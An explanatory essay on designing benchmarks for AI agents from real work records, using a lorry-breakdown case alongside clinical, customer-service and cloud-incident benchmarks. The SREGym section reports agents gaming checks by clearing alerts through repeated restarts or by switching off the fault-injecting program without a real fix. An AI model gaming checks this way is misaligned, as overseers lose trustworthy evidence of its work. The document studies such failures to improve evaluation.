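A second person who knows the trade then reads the case without the reference answer and says what they would do. If they propose something sensible that would be marked wrong under the reference answer, the designer has to revise that answer. The reader then compares every fact in the case with the timeline. In this example, they notice that the designer copied today's carrier directory, which lists Halden as approved. The company added Halden after the breakdown, so with that directory there would be no exception to handle. The designer replaces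 it with the version from that night.

| Part | Finished case |
|---|---|
| Starting situation | It is 02:10. The driver of lorry 31 phones to say that the engine and cooling have stopped. The load is chilled meals. According to the load sheet, it will stay safe for about six hours. |
| Task | The driver asks, "What do you want me to do?" |
| Information | That night's carrier directory, with approved firms marked. The policy: "Use approved carriers." |
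| Tools | A phone that reaches carriers, the workshop, the customer and the duty manager. The booking system. |
| Pass | The load is in a working refrigerated lorry by 08:10. If the carrier is unapproved, the duty manager agreed before the booking. |
| Fail | The load is still warming at 08:10, or the agent books an unapproved carrier without permission. |
| Withheld | The alternator, the dispatcher's choice, Omar's approval, the delivery. |

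Using today's systems creates another problem besides out-of-date case text, because some search tools learn from what their users look up. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) reports an audit of such tools. Access to just ten later queries raised recall, the share of relevant material found, by 0.65 to 1.36 percentage points when queries on similar topics arrived together, but made no clear difference when queries came in random order. Restoring the old documents is therefore not enough if the search tool has already learned from later queries.

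### How much hindsight can raise a score

The best measurement of hindsight leakage comes from medicine, where benchmark designers often build cases from discharge summaries, which hospitals write when patients leave. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) gave language models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients and asked for a diagnosis from a list of 50. One description contained only the arrival record and the patient's earlier medical history. Another was a summary written by a language model in the style of existing benchmarks and checked to make sure it didn't name the diagnosis. The last was the history section of the discharge summary.

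Four models averaged 25.4% correct with the arrival record, 39.7% with the benchmark-style summary and 45.3% with the discharge history. Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,091 other patients under rules they had fixed in advance. The gains over the arrival record were somewhat smaller, at 11.1 percentage points for the summary and 18.1 for the discharge history.

Deleting disease names from every version lowered the scores by 3 to 5 points but left the gaps unchanged. The clues were in ordinary clinical words, such as "melena" (black stools), which points to bleeding in the gut. A writer who knows the diagnosis may select the symptoms that fit it without naming it, just as a designer who knows about Halden may mention only two carriers.

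The database has no notes from the emergency physician who first saw the patient, so some of the extra information may have been available at the bedside. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as upper limits on the effect of hindsight. They also tested six agents that could order examinations. Each scored higher with the later texts, by an average of 7.2 points with the benchmark-style summary and 12.5 with the discharge history, but their ranking barely changed. Leaky cases may therefore still be good enough for choosing between two agents, while giving a false idea of how well either would do at work.

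Building cases automatically can also leak later information into them. *LEAF* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, collects news from before each forecast date. Experts found later information in 43 of 500 tasks (8.6%) when a program gathered the articles without further checks, and in 1.6% after two agents had checked each other's work. In *OracleProto* (2026), also a forecasting benchmark, 137 of 10,000 search results (1.37%) still stated facts from after the cutoff despite passing a filter. If such leaks were spread at random, an agent that read 50 results would have about an even chance of seeing at least one.

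### A test for leakage

A designer can test for leakage by giving a person or a language model only the text of the case, with no tools and no way to look anything up. If the solver names the answer much more often than it would by guessing, the text probably contains too much information.

Suppose the designer's first draft had read, "Norvik is three hours away. Halden is 40 minutes away but not approved." Almost any solver would answer that the dispatcher should get permission and book Halden. With the finished case, a solver can still reasonably suggest phoning the nearest refrigerated carrier, but it can't identify the firm. The designer can find which sentence leaks the answer by removing doubtful facts one at a time and rerunning the solver after each removal.

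Benchmarks with numerical data can use a similar test. *CLIR-Bench* (2026) asks multiple-choice questions about patients' measurements over time and compares each model's accuracy with and without those measurements. If the two scores are close, the measurements are not helping the model much.

A solver may score high because the case contains hindsight, because the case is easy, or because the solver saw it in training. A low score doesn't rule out hindsight, since a stronger solver might pick up a clue that a weaker one missed. Comparing two versions of the same case, as Zhu and colleagues did, avoids part of this problem because the solver and the patient stay the same.

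### Cases from published incident reviews

Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) built the cases in *CloudIR-Bench* from reviews that cloud companies publish after their services fail. They considered nine providers but dropped three whose reviews gave too little detail about causes and remedies, and Amazon Web Services because it had published only 17 reviews. This left 950 reviews: 429 from Atlassian, 176 from Google Cloud, 144 from GitHub, 120 from Microsoft Azure and 81 from Google Workspace. Of these, 911 give a cause and 832 describe how the engineers restored service.

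These reviews were full of hindsight. Two annotators independently marked the summary, cause and remedy in each report, and removed sentences from the summary that revealed the cause or remedy. They settled disagreements by discussion.

Before that discussion, Tran and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. For these three fields it was 0.89 to 0.91 at Azure and the two Google services, but only 0.63 to 0.64 at GitHub and Atlassian. They call the agreement strong overall, but GitHub and Atlassian supplied 60% of the reports, so the boundary between symptom and cause was fairly uncertain in most of the benchmark. None of the annotators had worked on the incidents, and they could not ask the engineers.

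One finished case concerns Gmail on 27 April 2022. Its summary is a single sentence about worldwide email delays. A separate field adds that some messages were unavailable or late and that Gmail rejected others with a request to retry. The reference cause is a configuration change that disrupted how Gmail handled traffic.

An engineer on duty could have looked up recent configuration changes, but a model that gets only this description has to guess. A test case built from a review therefore needs to give the model access to the evidence people had at the time, as well as leave out the cause. In the lorry case, the agent can use the directory and the phone, as the worker could.

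Some hindsight also remained. In another case, the summary includes how long customers were unable to attach files to support requests (five and a half hours), which nobody could have known until the problem ended. This detail probably does not help find the cause, but it shows how easily hindsight gets through when the source is a finished review.

### When the wrong cause gets a high score

Tran and colleagues tested eight models, all since superseded. They compared each predicted cause with the reference answer using four automatic measures. Three count shared words or phrases, and the fourth, BERTScore, uses a language model to estimate how similar the meanings are.

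GPT-4.1 had BERTScores of about 80 to 82 out of 100, depending on the provider. The weakest model scored 77 to 79, so the measure hardly separated them. Adding five similar past incidents to the prompt raised GPT-4.1's scores only modestly.

Human annotators then read 375 predicted causes, one from each of three models for each of 125 incidents. They accepted 99 (26.4%) but judged only seven of those to be precise. They accepted 34 of GPT-4.1's 125 predictions. They also accepted 25.9% of the remedies the three models proposed.

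The file-attachment incident shows how a wrong answer can score well. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. The model attributed the incident to a likely problem with "the backend service, API, or database" that handled uploads. Its answer still scored high because it repeated words from the reference, such as "file upload" and "users". Tran and colleagues explain that descriptions of causes often have the form "A due to B". The model can copy A, the symptom, from the summary and get most of the words right while being wrong about B.

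The same would happen with the lorry. "The dispatcher booked Halden because Norvik was three hours away" shares nearly all its words with "The dispatcher got approval and booked Halden because Norvik was three hours away," but it leaves out "got approval and," the most important words for grading exception handling.

### Cases from customer-service conversations

A language model can judge whether an answer is right even when the wording differs. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025) used this method for OlaBench, a benchmark based on customer-service conversations at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. They removed personal details and built 5,000 cases in three parts.

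The main part has 3,000 cases. To build it, the researchers filtered out uninformative messages and conversations that largely repeated others. Its cases average about 3.5 to 4 turns and cover systems that look up answers, follow a fixed workflow or choose their own tools. For the other two parts, which have 1,000 cases each, experts searched past conversations for possible safety problems. One part covers business risks, such as promising too much or admitting that the company is liable. The other covers hallucinations, meaning replies that sound convincing but contradict the facts, the retrieved documents or the way the business works.

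A judge model scores each reply from 1 to 5 for the quality of the dialogue, compliance with policy and use of tools. For the remaining two parts, judge models decide whether the reply contains a risk or a hallucination. With the 1-to-5 scores converted to fractions of 5, the overall score is

100 × (quality + policy + tools + (1 − risk rate) + (1 − hallucination rate)) ÷ 5.

Gao and colleagues had human experts score 200 cases on the same scales. The rank correlation between the judge and the experts was between 0.87 and 0.91, where 1 means both put the replies in the same order. On 5,000 human-labelled examples, the judges were right about risks 91.7% of the time and about hallucinations 82.6% of the time. More than one in six hallucination verdicts was therefore wrong, so a small difference between two models on that measure is weak evidence that one hallucinates less than the other.

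| Model (2025) | Overall | Policy, 1–5 | Risk rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.58 | 3.62 | 40.6% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.84 | 3.77 | 32.7% | 20.1% |
| OlaMind, ByteDance's own system | 83.64 | 4.19 | 8.7% | 19.7% |

OlaMind had an advantage because Gao and colleagues built its best version on the same commercial model that they used to judge quality, policy and tools, and trained it with rewards for the same three things. Tran and colleagues had decided against a model judge partly because models tend to score their own predictions higher.

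Better evidence for OlaMind comes from live service, where Gao and colleagues randomly assigned users to it or to the existing system. With OlaMind, the share of conversations that users marked as resolved rose by 28.9% in community support and 18.4% in livestreaming, and fewer cases went to human staff.

The live results also show how the choice of cases affects failure rates. Staff who checked OlaMind's conversations every day after launch found serious business risks in fewer than 0.05% of them, compared with 8.7% on the benchmark. A set of difficult conversations is useful for finding weaknesses, but its failure rate is a poor guide to how often the system fails in ordinary use.

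The policy score, like the call reviews in Nashville, measures compliance with written rules and may penalise a justified departure from them. The listed risks include promising a policy exception that the company cannot guarantee, so an agent that offered a refund for the neighbour's parcel might well lose marks.

### Questions from engineers' chat

Multiple-choice questions avoid the grading problem. *ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) contains 750 of them, based on 63 software incidents at Datadog, a company that makes monitoring tools. The questions are about 142 sets of measurements over time, such as error counts or processor use. Engineers had posted these measurements as graphs in Slack, a workplace chat service, while they worked on the incidents in March 2025.

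A program filled in question templates for each graph. Xie and colleagues then gave an "oracle" model the question, the graph and the entire Slack discussion, and it proposed answer options and picked the right one. For questions about when an anomaly started or ended, they told it to take the options from the graph, not the discussion. Another model filtered out unsuitable questions, and Xie and colleagues checked and corrected the rest by hand.

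This is a sensible use of hindsight. The model that prepares the answer is given everything the engineers eventually worked out, while the model under test gets only the graph and a short description of what the graph measures.

The questions come in three levels: whether a graph contains an anomaly, what the anomaly is like (for example, when it started or how large it is), and how anomalies in two graphs are related. Two specialists in software monitoring and two other time-series researchers each answered a sample of 188 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

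| | All | Is there an anomaly? | What is it like? | How are two related? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 24.5 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Most frequent answer | 45.1 | 84.7 | 30.1 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5 without the data | 32.9 | 82.9 | 21.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5 | 62.7 | 82.0 | 55.9 | 62.5 |
| Datadog's own model | 63.9 | 84.7 | 55.6 | 64.6 |
| Other researchers | 69.7 | 80.4 | 63.2 | 72.0 |
| Monitoring specialists | 72.7 | 89.3 | 67.7 | 71.4 |

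Running GPT-5 without the data is the leakage test described above. On the two harder levels it did little better than random guessing, so the questions and options revealed very little about the answers. On the easiest level it did as well without the graph as with it, because engineers mostly post graphs that look wrong and "yes, there is an anomaly" is nearly always correct. The graph did help on a measure that gives "yes" and "no" equal weight: GPT-5 scored 66.9 with it and 53.9 without.

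People and models made different mistakes. A perfect judge that chose the right answer whenever either a specialist or a model had found it would score 87.2%. In April 2026, Datadog's *ARFBench Multimodal Time Series Reasoning Leaderboard* still listed the same models and scores as the original study, so these results do not cover the models of late 2026.

### What multiple choice leaves out

Xie and colleagues chose this format because experts often disagree about when an anomaly begins. With five options, the right one only has to be closer than the others. They acknowledge that the benchmark therefore omits open-ended questions engineers ask during an incident, such as whether to add computing capacity, and that a single question and answer does not fully test an agent.

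Zumarraga, Steno and colleagues (2026) argue in *TimeRLM* that multiple-choice questions let models avoid locating an anomaly precisely. They generated artificial signals and tested models on them with both multiple-choice and open questions. One multiple-choice question is whether the anomaly began before or after a given time. In the open version, the model must mark the anomaly's start and end, and its score is the overlap between its interval and the true one, divided by the total time the two cover. None of the existing models they compared averaged more than 0.329 out of 1. When models also had to name the type of anomaly, and scored zero if they got it wrong, the best of them scored 0.072. The researchers' own system, which examines the signal by writing and running code, scored 0.682 on the first task and 0.745 on the second.

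The loss is greater when the original episode involved a series of actions. As a multiple-choice question, the lorry case might look like this:

> What should the dispatcher do? (A) Wait for Norvik. (B) Book Halden. (C) Get the duty manager's approval, then book Halden. (D) Wait for a mechanic.

A model can choose C just because it sounds the most responsible. The option mentions Omar, so the model does not have to search the directory, find out how far away anyone is or come up with the idea of phoning him. It also cannot reserve Norvik's lorry as a precaution while it waits for Omar to answer, and the question does not test what it would do if he didn't pick up. Option A would also get the food into a cold lorry in time, but the format allows only one right answer.

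The full case doesn't have to be much harder to grade. A program can check the test's phone log and booking system to see whether approval came before the booking and whether a refrigerated lorry had the load by 08:10.

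## How is the situation rebuilt so that an agent can act in it?

A record shows what followed from the worker's actions, but an agent may act differently. On the night of the lorry breakdown, the dispatcher phoned two carriers, Norvik and Halden. Suppose an agent searches the same directory and phones Keld, an approved carrier 50 minutes away. Nobody phoned Keld that night, so the record doesn't show whether anyone would have answered or whether Keld had a refrigerated lorry free. If Keld would have answered and had a lorry free, the agent has found a better solution than the dispatcher's, because booking Keld needs no special approval. Otherwise, the agent has only lost a minute. The test environment has to give the agent some reply, and that reply may determine whether the agent passes.

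Even actions in the record can turn out differently if the agent takes them at a different time. Norvik offered a lorry at 02:15, but by 03:00 another customer might have taken it. Omar, the duty manager, approved Halden after the dispatcher had collected both offers. If an agent phones him at 02:12 with no offers to report, he may tell it to call back.

Evaluators can deal with this in four ways. They can stop the test at the agent's first decision, replay a stored snapshot, recreate the fault in a live test system, or have a language model simulate the tools' replies. The most detailed examples come from software operations, where computers record much of what happens and a team can break a copy of a system without harming anyone.

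### Stopping at the first decision

If the test ends after the agent makes one decision, nobody has to invent a reply to that decision. The test is also inexpensive to run, and every agent faces the same situation. CloudIR-Bench and ARFBench are similar in that the model gives a single answer and never learns what that answer would have led to.

In the lorry case, though, the first decision does little to distinguish a careful agent from a careless one, because both would probably phone a carrier or the workshop at 02:10. The difference appears several steps later, when the careless agent books an unapproved firm without asking.

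The designer can move the decision point to 02:24, just before the call to Omar. That tests the right decision, but the agent starts with offers the dispatcher obtained. An agent that would have phoned only approved carriers has to make a decision it might never have faced, and one that would have spent an hour waiting for a mechanic benefits from the dispatcher's quicker work. Making several cases from the same night, each starting a little later, covers more of the decisions. These cases still can't show whether an agent recovers from its own mistakes, because each one begins with the dispatcher's choices.

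### Datadog's snapshots of real incidents

With a snapshot, the agent can investigate for any number of steps. It chooses what to look at, and the environment returns the stored reply. Barton's *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* describes how Datadog does this for Bits Investigation, its agent for finding the causes of software failures. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, which means keeping online services running.) This is Datadog's account of its own product.

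Datadog built the platform after an apparent improvement backfired. Its engineers had started giving Bits the name of the affected service at the start of each investigation. This worked in a handful of internal tests, but it also brought in a lot of irrelevant data, and other kinds of investigation got worse. The engineers noticed only when Bits began to miss causes widely in internal use. Testing each tool separately had not revealed the problem, because Bits could get correct data from several tools and combine it wrongly. Rerunning live investigations didn't help much, since the systems kept changing and the monitoring data eventually expired.

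Each test case, which Datadog calls a label, therefore pairs the reference cause (for example, a program ran out of memory and the system shut it down) with a snapshot of the signals available at the time. Bits can see only the snapshot. According to Barton, the snapshot preserves the queries an agent would need (where to find memory measurements, logs and recent software releases) and the relationships between the signals, but not the raw data. Datadog isolates the cases from one another so that Bits can't use information from one incident in the next.

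Datadog's engineers first wrote the cases by hand from the company's own alerts, which took too long. The company then began building them from customers' feedback on Bits's investigations. This produced cases roughly ten times as fast, though the incidents customers comment on are not a random sample. Finally, Datadog had Bits prepare the cases for human review. Bits turns a comment such as "it was slow" into a statement about which service was slow, and drafts the chain of causes. The time to validate a case fell by more than 95% in a week, and people now mainly check the cases with low confidence scores.

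Bits therefore helps write the answers that Datadog later grades it against. If it tends to mistake a symptom for a cause, the same mistake could get into the reference answer, and Bits would pass. Barton mentions several studies that compared Bits's drafts with human judgements, but gives no figures.

The early snapshots also contained only signals connected with the cause, and Bits did better on them than in real investigations. Barton compares this to an open-book exam with only the relevant pages. Datadog began storing unrelated data too, such as data from components that belonged to the same team or had a similar name. The original data for the old snapshots had expired, so Datadog could not expand them. It discarded many of them and built new cases with a wider scope. The pass rate fell by roughly 11% and the number of cases by 35%.

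Some of the fall in the pass rate may be due to the change in the set of cases, not to the clutter. Barton writes that the new tests predict how Bits behaves in production, again without publishing the comparison. But a tidy snapshot can make a case easier for the agent. If the lorry environment stored only the calls that the dispatcher made, Norvik and Halden would be the only two of the 32 carriers to answer the phone, and an agent could find the right firm just by noticing who picks up.

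### Storing every reply in advance

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided most such gaps by taking snapshots while the fault was still active. The researchers staged all 754 cases rather than using real incidents. They collected 57 kinds of fault from technical documentation, developer forums and research papers, and injected them into two demonstration applications, a web shop with 11 small services and a train-ticket site with 41. Both run on Kubernetes, widely used software that manages programs across many servers. An AI agent checked that each fault had taken effect as planned, and the researchers dropped 46 of 800 planned cases because the symptoms were unstable or impossible to diagnose.

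They then ran 12 diagnostic tools on each broken system, using the services, servers and files that existed in that case, and stored the outputs. The shop has 599 stored outputs per case on average, and the ticket site has 1,708. During the test, an agent can request any of these outputs in any order.

This largely solves the problem of untaken actions, but only for actions that gather information without changing anything, such as reading a log. It doesn't work for phoning Norvik, because the call may lead Norvik to hold a lorry. The method also requires access to the system while it is broken, whereas a designer who starts from last year's incident log has only the information somebody happened to keep.

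Even in Cloud-OpsBench, a query that the snapshot does not cover returns an error or an empty result. This could mislead an agent, because an empty result is sometimes a real clue. For example, if the list of programs behind a service is empty, nothing is answering that service's requests. Wang and colleagues also describe agents that tested a connection on the wrong port and mistook the resulting failure for a symptom of the incident.

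Fixed replies let evaluators check whether an agent had good grounds for its answer. In one case, Kubernetes was set to send shipping requests to any program labeled "shipping_service", but the program's label was "shippingservice", without the underscore. The agent saw that nothing was answering and that Kubernetes was looking for "shipping_service". It correctly reported a mismatch, but it had not looked at the program's label.

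Cases of this kind have a formula for the evidence an agent needs:

A and [D or (B and C)]

Here A is the fact that nothing is answering, B is the label that Kubernetes looks for, C is the label that the program has, and D is a configuration file that contains both labels. To score an investigation, Wang and colleagues take the average across an "and" and the best branch of an "or". The agent in the example had found A and B, so it scored

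[1 + max(0, (1 + 0) ÷ 2)] ÷ 2 = 0.75.

Only a score of 1 counts as complete evidence.

GPT-5, a 2025 model since superseded, named the right component and the right kind of fault in 68% of cases on each application. It did so without complete evidence in 33.1% of all cases on the web shop, nearly half of those it got right, and in 29.4% of all cases on the ticket site. Wang and colleagues examined 100 investigations in which three models reached correct diagnoses without complete evidence. In 73, the agent had stopped at an error message without tracing it to its source, and in 22 it had guessed from ambiguous evidence. In the other five, the agent had good evidence that the formula did not count.

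A lucky guess matters more when the job includes making the repair. Someone repairing the shipping service needs to know the program's actual label, or they may change the wrong one. Cloud-OpsBench cannot test the repair itself, because its stored replies stay the same whatever the agent does.

### Breaking a live system

A live test system can respond to an agent's repairs. *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) starts a fresh Kubernetes system for each scenario, with a demonstration web shop, monitoring tools and a mechanism that causes the fault. The agent receives an alert, such as one for a high error rate in the shop's advertising service. It can query the system, run commands and try to clear the alert.

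The first version of Jha and colleagues' *ITBench* had 94 scenarios, of which 42 concerned service failures and the rest compliance and costs. The best agents resolved 13.8% of the service failures. The later conference version has 102 scenarios and gives a figure of 11.4%. Both results come from models that are long out of date.

Jha and colleagues, most of whom work at IBM, based ITBench's service failures on incidents in IBM's own online products. The scenarios, which include a cache that grows until memory runs out and a program installed from the wrong file, preserve the kind of fault that IBM's engineers met. This links ITBench more closely to real work than most benchmarks with injected faults, but the link is still loose because the agent works in a demonstration shop, without IBM's systems, its customers or the engineers' conversations.

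Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), three of whom had also worked on ITBench, report in *SREGym* that an agent could clear the alert in 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems by repeatedly restarting programs, without fixing anything. In some benchmarks, agents could also find the program that was causing the fault and switch it off. *SREGym* therefore hides that program and checks whether the fault has gone and the system is healthy, not just whether the alert has stopped.

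SREGym has 90 problems. Clark and colleagues took 34 directly from ITBench and another benchmark, wrote 43 that resemble them, and added 13 with new kinds of failure, including disk errors and faults that interact. They designed these from what engineers and researchers know about how systems fail, not from records of particular incidents.

In one of the new problems, a hotel-booking application gives up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retries it up to 30 times. A brief load on the processor slows the application while it is handling 3,000 requests a second. Requests time out, and the retries keep the system overloaded even after the processor has recovered. An agent that looks only at the processor will find nothing wrong. To understand the failure, an agent has to connect the retry settings with the system's capacity limit, and none of the agents tested on problems of this type identified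 both.

Clark and colleagues ran every problem three times in a quiet system and three times with unrelated disturbances, such as a few lost messages or a program that crashes and restarts. They introduced two disturbances at random every five minutes. A language model graded each diagnosis with a checklist of nine yes-or-no questions and agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sample diagnoses. The table shows success rates in percent, first without disturbances and then with them.

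| Agent and model | Found the cause | Fixed the failure | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6 → 62.6 | 75.6 → 76.3 | 60.7 → 53.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 63.7 → 61.9 | 53.3 → 45.9 |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 → 51.5 | 78.5 → 61.1 | 54.8 → 39.6 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 → 38.1 | 40.4 → 41.9 | 27.4 → 26.7 |

These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The comparison is still the best support for Datadog's point about clutter, because the problems were the same with and without disturbances. Three of the four combinations found the cause about 10 percentage points less often when there were disturbances. Clark and colleagues saw agents settle on the first plausible anomaly. In several cases, an agent came across the real cause but ignored it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was investigating.

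The table also shows that agents fixed the problem in 22% to 62% of runs where their diagnosis was wrong, depending on the agent and the conditions. Some recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy, while others saw that the failure persisted and tried something else. An agent can only try again like this in a live system. It would fail a snapshot test scored on the diagnosis.

### Should the system be live or stored?

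Clark and colleagues argue that a snapshot leaves out the skills a benchmark should measure. An engineer forms a theory, tries something and watches how the system responds, and they say a snapshot reduces this work to sorting through logs. Wang and colleagues reply, in effect, that two agents in a live system may not face the same incident. The same injected fault can vary in severity and in how far it spreads, depending on what else the system is doing at the time. One agent may therefore do better than another only because its incident was easier.

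SREGym's results suggest that this is a real problem. On the 13 new kinds of failure, Claude Code succeeded at both tasks in 11 of 39 runs without disturbances and 19 of 39 with them. Disturbances are unlikely to make the work easier, so much of the difference is probably due to chance. More runs would help, but each one takes a lot of computing, since it involves setting up a clean system, generating customer traffic, and injecting and checking the fault.

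Some designers compromise by recreating a fault in a live system once and storing the result. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) does this with 59 service failures from the ITBench project, 19 of which are not public. The agent gets the alerts, logs, measurements and a map of the system as files, and can search them with ordinary commands for up to 100 turns. It then lists the components that caused the incident. If it misses any real cause, it scores 0. Otherwise its score is

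(number of real causes listed) ÷ (number of components listed).

An agent that names the only real cause and one innocent component therefore scores 0.5.

When the benchmark came out in May 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%. For late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* lists GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, took the fewest turns (12.9 per task) but was not in the top three.

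Longer investigations did not necessarily produce better scores. At launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. Artificial Analysis and IBM explain that models that investigate longer tend to list additional components, sometimes including the software that injected the fault. They lose marks for these additions, even though that software did cause the failure. Ordinary incidents involve no such software, so some of the errors that ITBench-AA counts could not occur at work.

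*ORCA-Bench* gives agents a longer history to search. To build it, Gong, Choi and colleagues ran a 19-service demonstration shop for six days and collected more than 50 gigabytes of monitoring data. Agents search this data with the tools engineers use, and can also read the shop's source code. Wang and colleagues note that agents are querying a fixed six-day history, although Gong and colleagues call the environment live. An agent can look into an incident that began many hours before anyone reported it, but because the history is fixed, it can't try out a repair.

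The 1,079 tasks are all based on injected faults, except for some controls in which nothing is wrong. They differ in how soon someone notices the problem, how many faults overlap and how precise the first report is. Many tasks probably share the same faults, since a thousand separate incidents would hardly fit into six days. If so, the benchmark covers less variety than the number of tasks suggests.

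The best of five models found every cause in 25.3% of medium-difficulty incidents. On the hardest tasks, which began with a report as vague as "users are reporting site issues", the best result was 10%. Real records often begin with a complaint like that. If a designer rewrites the complaint to say which service is failing, the agent has less to work out for itself.

Gong and colleagues also removed the source code, and accuracy fell by 9 to 16 percentage points for every model. An agent's score can therefore be too high if the snapshot leaves out the clutter, or too low if it leaves out something the workers could consult.

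Gong and colleagues expect agents to do even worse in real companies, where systems are larger and much of the knowledge is unwritten. They may be right, but agents in a real company can also learn about its systems over time, which the agents in the benchmark could not. Traversal, the company behind the benchmark, sells an AI product for this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion that general-purpose models are not enough.

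In all five benchmarks with injected faults, the designers know the cause of each incident because they chose the fault. Since these incidents didn't arise in real work, none of the benchmarks shows how a worker dealt with them. Datadog's cases come from real incidents, but the cause is sometimes less certain.

### Letting a language model play the tools

Evaluators can't inject a fault into a carrier's night shift. When the environment consists of other people, or of systems that evaluators can't copy, a language model can make up the replies instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) tests how convincing such replies can be. The paper is mainly about forecasting how OpenAI's models will behave after release, but one experiment deals with agents that use tools.

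The study used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. The researchers kept the beginning of each session and had a newer model, GPT-5.5, continue in place of GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 might run a command that GPT-5.4 never ran. Running that command on OpenAI's real systems would have been risky, because an untested model might leak data or damage something, and such tests are meant to find these problems beforehand. GPT-5.4 therefore simulated the tools' responses.

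Williams and colleagues gave this simulator four aids:

- **The original session.** If the new model makes the same request as the old one, the simulator can return the same reply. It can also reproduce failures from that day, such as a service that was briefly unavailable.
- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator can run many commands on a copy and report what really happens.
- **A database of earlier requests and replies from other sessions.** These show what a particular tool's replies usually look like.
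- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned, without changing anything.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw the beginning of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is close to chance. Each aid helped by itself, and they helped more in combination.

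The improvement is large, but the conditions were favourable. Williams and colleagues used only sessions for which they had the complete code, and over eight rounds they alternated between improving the simulator's instructions and the judge's. Another judge, or an engineer who knew the code, might have spotted more of the simulations.

More importantly, a convincing reply may not be the true one. At two in the morning, Keld could believably say either "Sorry, nothing until six" or "We can be with you in 50 minutes", and a judge could not tell which Keld would have said. With the second reply, the agent has an easy solution, but with the first, the agent has to go back to the directory.

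The aids also help least where the designer needs them most. Williams and colleagues note that the original session is less useful when the new model takes a substantially different path. In their experiment the copied code could often make up for this, because a computer can work out what a new command would do. The lorry case has no equivalent to the copied code, since a database of earlier calls might show how Keld's staff talk but not where Keld's lorries were that night.

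### Choosing a method for the lorry

| Method | Cost | Repeatability | Realism | If the agent phones Keld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first decision | Low | High, since every agent faces the same situation | A real situation, but only one step of the work | The test ends before anyone answers |
| Replay a snapshot | High to collect, low for each run | High, since the same query gets the same reply | Real signals, if someone stored enough of them in time, but no reaction to a repair | An error or silence, unless the snapshot includes Keld |
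| Recreate the fault in a live system | High for every run | Lower, since the fault can vary between runs | The system really reacts, but it is usually smaller than a working one and the designer picks the fault | Not possible without Keld's cooperation |
| Simulate the replies | Moderate, with a model call for each reply and work to prepare the aids | Lower, unless the designer fixes the facts in advance | Convincing replies that may be false | An invented answer |

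A designer can combine these methods. For the lorry, the most practical arrangement is probably to fix the facts in advance and let a language model put them into words. The designer lists all 32 carriers, noting whether anyone answers at that hour and how soon a refrigerated lorry could arrive. The dispatcher's calls supply the entries for Norvik and Halden. For the others, the company may have records of past night bookings, or somebody can phone the firms and ask what they usually have available. The model playing Keld must stick to Keld's entry, so every agent that calls Keld gets the same offer.

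Omar needs an entry too. He can tell the designer what he wanted to know before he agreed to Halden, and the model playing him can ask for the same information. If an agent phones too early, the model can tell it to find out who is available and call back, which is better than automatically saying yes.

Keld's entry is still a guess, so the designer should run two versions of the case, one where Keld has a lorry and one where it doesn't. An agent that passes only when Keld has a lorry passed because of the designer's guess. If it passes both, its result doesn't depend on what Keld would have said.

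## Is what the worker did the right answer?

The simplest way to grade an agent is to check whether it did what the worker did. The worker would have had to answer for a mistake, which is rarely true of a benchmark designer. The worker also knew things an outsider would not, such as which carriers pick up the phone at night. And since the case is over, evaluators can often look up how it ended.

All of this makes the worker's action good evidence of the right answer, but the action may still be wrong. Responsible people get tired, hurry, and respond to how their employer pays them. Two people with the same local knowledge may decide differently, and a good result may be luck.

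### What the job rewards

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace, in August 2024. The workers were remote freelancers. Alibaba paid them by the chat, with a bonus for quality, and gave them decision trees with set replies for common problems. They had about three chats open at once, and a chat lasted just under eight minutes on average.

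A record from this workplace shows what a worker typed while two other customers were waiting. That may have been a sensible way to do the job, but an agent that can give each customer its full attention should probably do better.

In the second half of the month, 302 of the workers supervised an AI agent that answered standard requests, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. Monitoring software passed 4,879 of the agent's chats to a worker because the agent couldn't handle the request, and 954 because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. After taking over, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages when the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful, compared with 10.0 in the other chats. A language model rated their messages to these customers as showing less effort to seek information and offer solutions, but about as much empathy.

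Wang and colleagues suggest that workers tried less hard because they thought these customers were already lost. Workers had nearly as many exchanges with these customers as with those in the technical chats (5.1 and 5.5). The researchers also report that workers accounted for 43% of the exchanges in these chats and 65% in the technical ones, but this exaggerates the difference because frustrated customers reached a human later, after more exchanges with the agent. Even so, an evaluator who uses escalated complaints as examples of good exception handling may be including some of the workers' less careful work.

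### What the outcome can tell a grader

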